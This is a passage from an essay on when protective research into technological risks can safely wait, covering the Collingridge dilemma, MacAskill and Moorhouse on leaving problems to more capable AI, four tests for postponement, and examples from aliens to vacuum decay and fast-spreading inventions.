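In the examples so far, people could hold a technology back until they knew enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that societies can do this. In a 1980 book he argued that people can't foresee a technology's social effects while it is new. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people discover the harm, he argued, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that controlling it is very difficult.

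Waiting therefore has two drawbacks that the simple example leaves out. People may learn mainly by letting the technology spread, and the longer it spreads, the less they can do with what they learn. If the harm becomes clear after 20 years but firms and voters will resist any change after ten, people will learn of it a decade too late.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers often cite the dilemma without reading them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options available, choose technologies that people can correct when they turn out badly, and prevent any one of them from becoming too entrenched. For example, many small power stations would be easier to change than a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling add that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar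 decisions, even before they know how a particular technology works.

The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews the roughly 40 years since Collingridge wrote and finds that industrial democracies have often controlled new technologies quite well, particularly when the harm is of a familiar kind. For example, chemists already know what exhaust gases do, even if the engine that produces them is entirely new. Societies have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where designers built in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. The article reports that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more, while coal-fired power caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States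 in 2010 alone.

These successes give another reason to do theoretical work early. If scientists already understand a mechanism of harm, they can recognize a new technology that would trigger it, even if nobody could have predicted the technology. Anyone who now proposed a chemical that carried bromine into the stratosphere would meet objections immediately, because chemists worked out the reactions while studying CFCs.

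But much of the success was catching up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. According to the article, this pattern counts as a success only if nature can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing or changing irreversibly. An existential catastrophe fails that condition, so the record is much less reassuring about the worst risks.

Interested parties can also influence how people read uncertain evidence. The article describes work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can be caught each year without ruining the stock. Those who profit from fishing press governments to assume the number is high. A society that waits for better evidence may therefore keep taking the risk in the meantime, which is the opposite of what Arrow and Fisher had in mind.

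### Leaving problems to later machines

People can also wait for AI systems far more capable than humans. If such systems are coming, it might be best to create them safely and leave other difficult problems to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines this idea, assuming that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

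They accept the case for waiting on some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. If later systems could do ten years of present research in a month, ten years' work today would bring the final answer forward by only about a month. They also think that nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late in the process, so preparing for them now has little value, although they would like a few people to develop expertise.

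But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could then use a more capable system to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. AI might also damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

Other problems come late, but people can only deal with them early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last major one has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians and company directors usually serve for years, and faster machines would not necessarily shorten either process. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part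 in the American deliberations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% share of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. Such an agreement becomes less appealing as people gain information, so this is an unusual case where waiting to learn more removes an option. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the other side also gets the information, which changes what it will accept.

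MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend postponing exposure to some risks. Countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people have better advice before making a choice that may be permanent. The reasoning is the same as for holding back a technology while research continues.

This argument is persuasive about treaties and the distribution of power, where the delay comes from human institutions. It is harder to assess for scientific dangers, because it depends on which capabilities AI develops first. Leaving a problem to later AI also assumes that the AI will be reliable and that its owners will follow its advice. If either assumption is wrong, the problem will remain unsolved and the time to work on it will be gone.

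### Four tests for postponement

These arguments suggest four tests for whether people can safely postpone protective work. They concern lead time, warning, reversibility and serial depth.

Lead time matters because an answer is useful only if it arrives before exposure, or at least before the harm becomes unavoidable. Whether the lead time is long enough depends on how long protection would take, including the years needed to negotiate a treaty or replace an industry.

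A plan to act later needs a warning to trigger it. The warning has to come well before the catastrophe, and somebody has to be able to recognise it. Temperature measurements, combined with a theory to explain them, gave decades of warning about climate change, but the early measurements alone persuaded few people.

If people can stop or undo an exposure once it has begun, they can learn from experience, and postponing the research does less harm. Whether they can do so depends on society as well as on physics, as Collingridge saw. A government can in principle ban a product at any time, but it may be unable to once millions of people rely on it.

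Serial depth, the number of research steps people must take in sequence, sets a minimum time that no amount of funding can shorten. Six steps of about five years each take about 30 years.

These considerations give a latest safe starting date, which is the expected date of exposure minus the time needed for successive research steps and for putting protection in place. But people rarely know the date of exposure. Suppose it is equally likely to come in any year from 10 to 60 years from now, and research and protection together take 20 years. Starting today leaves a 20% chance of being too late, and starting in ten years leaves a 40% chance. Each year of delay adds two percentage points, which people should compare with how much better the later work would be. If they used only the average date, 35 years away, they would wrongly conclude that they could wait 15 years without risk.

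The tests also assume that some useful work is possible. If nothing people do today would help, starting early gains nothing, whatever the other answers are.

### Aliens, the Sun and the vacuum

The risk of hostile aliens does badly on most of the tests for whether a risk can wait, although Bostrom uses it as an example of one that can. Nobody knows the lead time. The warning might be very short, because a fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light from 100 light years away would arrive about a year after the light from its departure. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same journey would give up to 900 years of warning to anyone able to detect it. A conquest might well be permanent, and developing a defence could take centuries of successive discoveries.

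Waiting is still reasonable, because nobody knows which discoveries a defence would need, and people are likely to make many of them for other reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a star system may be fairly easy to defend once its inhabitants have the technology. But sending powerful signals to other stars might increase the risk, and a signal can't be called back. We lose little by holding off, so it makes sense to postpone sending signals as well as building the defence.

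The gradual brightening of the Sun passes all four tests easily. The Sun becomes roughly 1% brighter every hundred million years and will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Astronomers understand why, and can measure the change long before it becomes dangerous. Even if a solution took 10,000 years of successive discoveries, that would be only 0.001% of the time available, so the only urgent task is to survive other dangers in the meantime. People could also adjust their solution, such as a sunshade in space, as they went along.

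It can be a mistake to treat a danger such as vacuum decay as a single problem when deciding whether it can wait. Natural vacuum decay would give no warning, and nobody could stop or reverse it, so further research on protection would be pointless at present. The natural risk also appears small, since Tegmark and Bostrom put its upper limit at about one in a billion a year.

If an experiment might cause vacuum decay, people can avoid the risk by not running it, and they can delay it for as long as they need to work out the theory. The theory has to come first because nobody would survive to learn from the experiment if it did cause decay. For existing colliders, physicists could compare the collisions with those of cosmic rays. For a machine that created conditions found nowhere in nature, they might need new fundamental physics, and nobody can say how many steps that would take. It would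 be reasonable to begin the safety analysis when engineers first propose such a machine, and to make construction depend on the result.

### An invention that spreads quickly

A fast-spreading invention is the hardest of these cases to deal with later. Suppose a new technology has 100 users, and the number doubles every month. After a year there will be about 400,000 users, and after 20 months about 100 million. If the harm takes a year to become clear and a law takes another eight months to pass, the law will apply to 100 million people instead of 400,000. If anyone can copy the invention at home, the law may come too late to matter.

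Early growth would give little warning, because the number of users looks small for most of the time available. In this example, half of the first 100 million users join in the last month. The harm may also appear only once many people have the invention, or once a single malicious person does. Research on a defence that began after release would have at most 20 months, enough for perhaps one or two difficult steps.

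Whether people can reverse a technology's spread depends partly on who controls the supply. Governments would have had far less success restricting CFCs if every household had been able to make its own. An inventor who keeps a technology on a few closely guarded machines, or sells it through a supplier who can stop providing it, keeps some ability to withdraw it, but loses that ability as soon as they publish complete instructions.

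The last good opportunity to learn about such an invention is therefore before its release. Its makers can test it, ask others to look for harms they have missed, and release it in stages long enough for problems to appear. But they can do this only for inventions they suspect might be dangerous. If nobody suspects a danger, they will treat the invention like any other new product, and people will learn about the danger from its effects.
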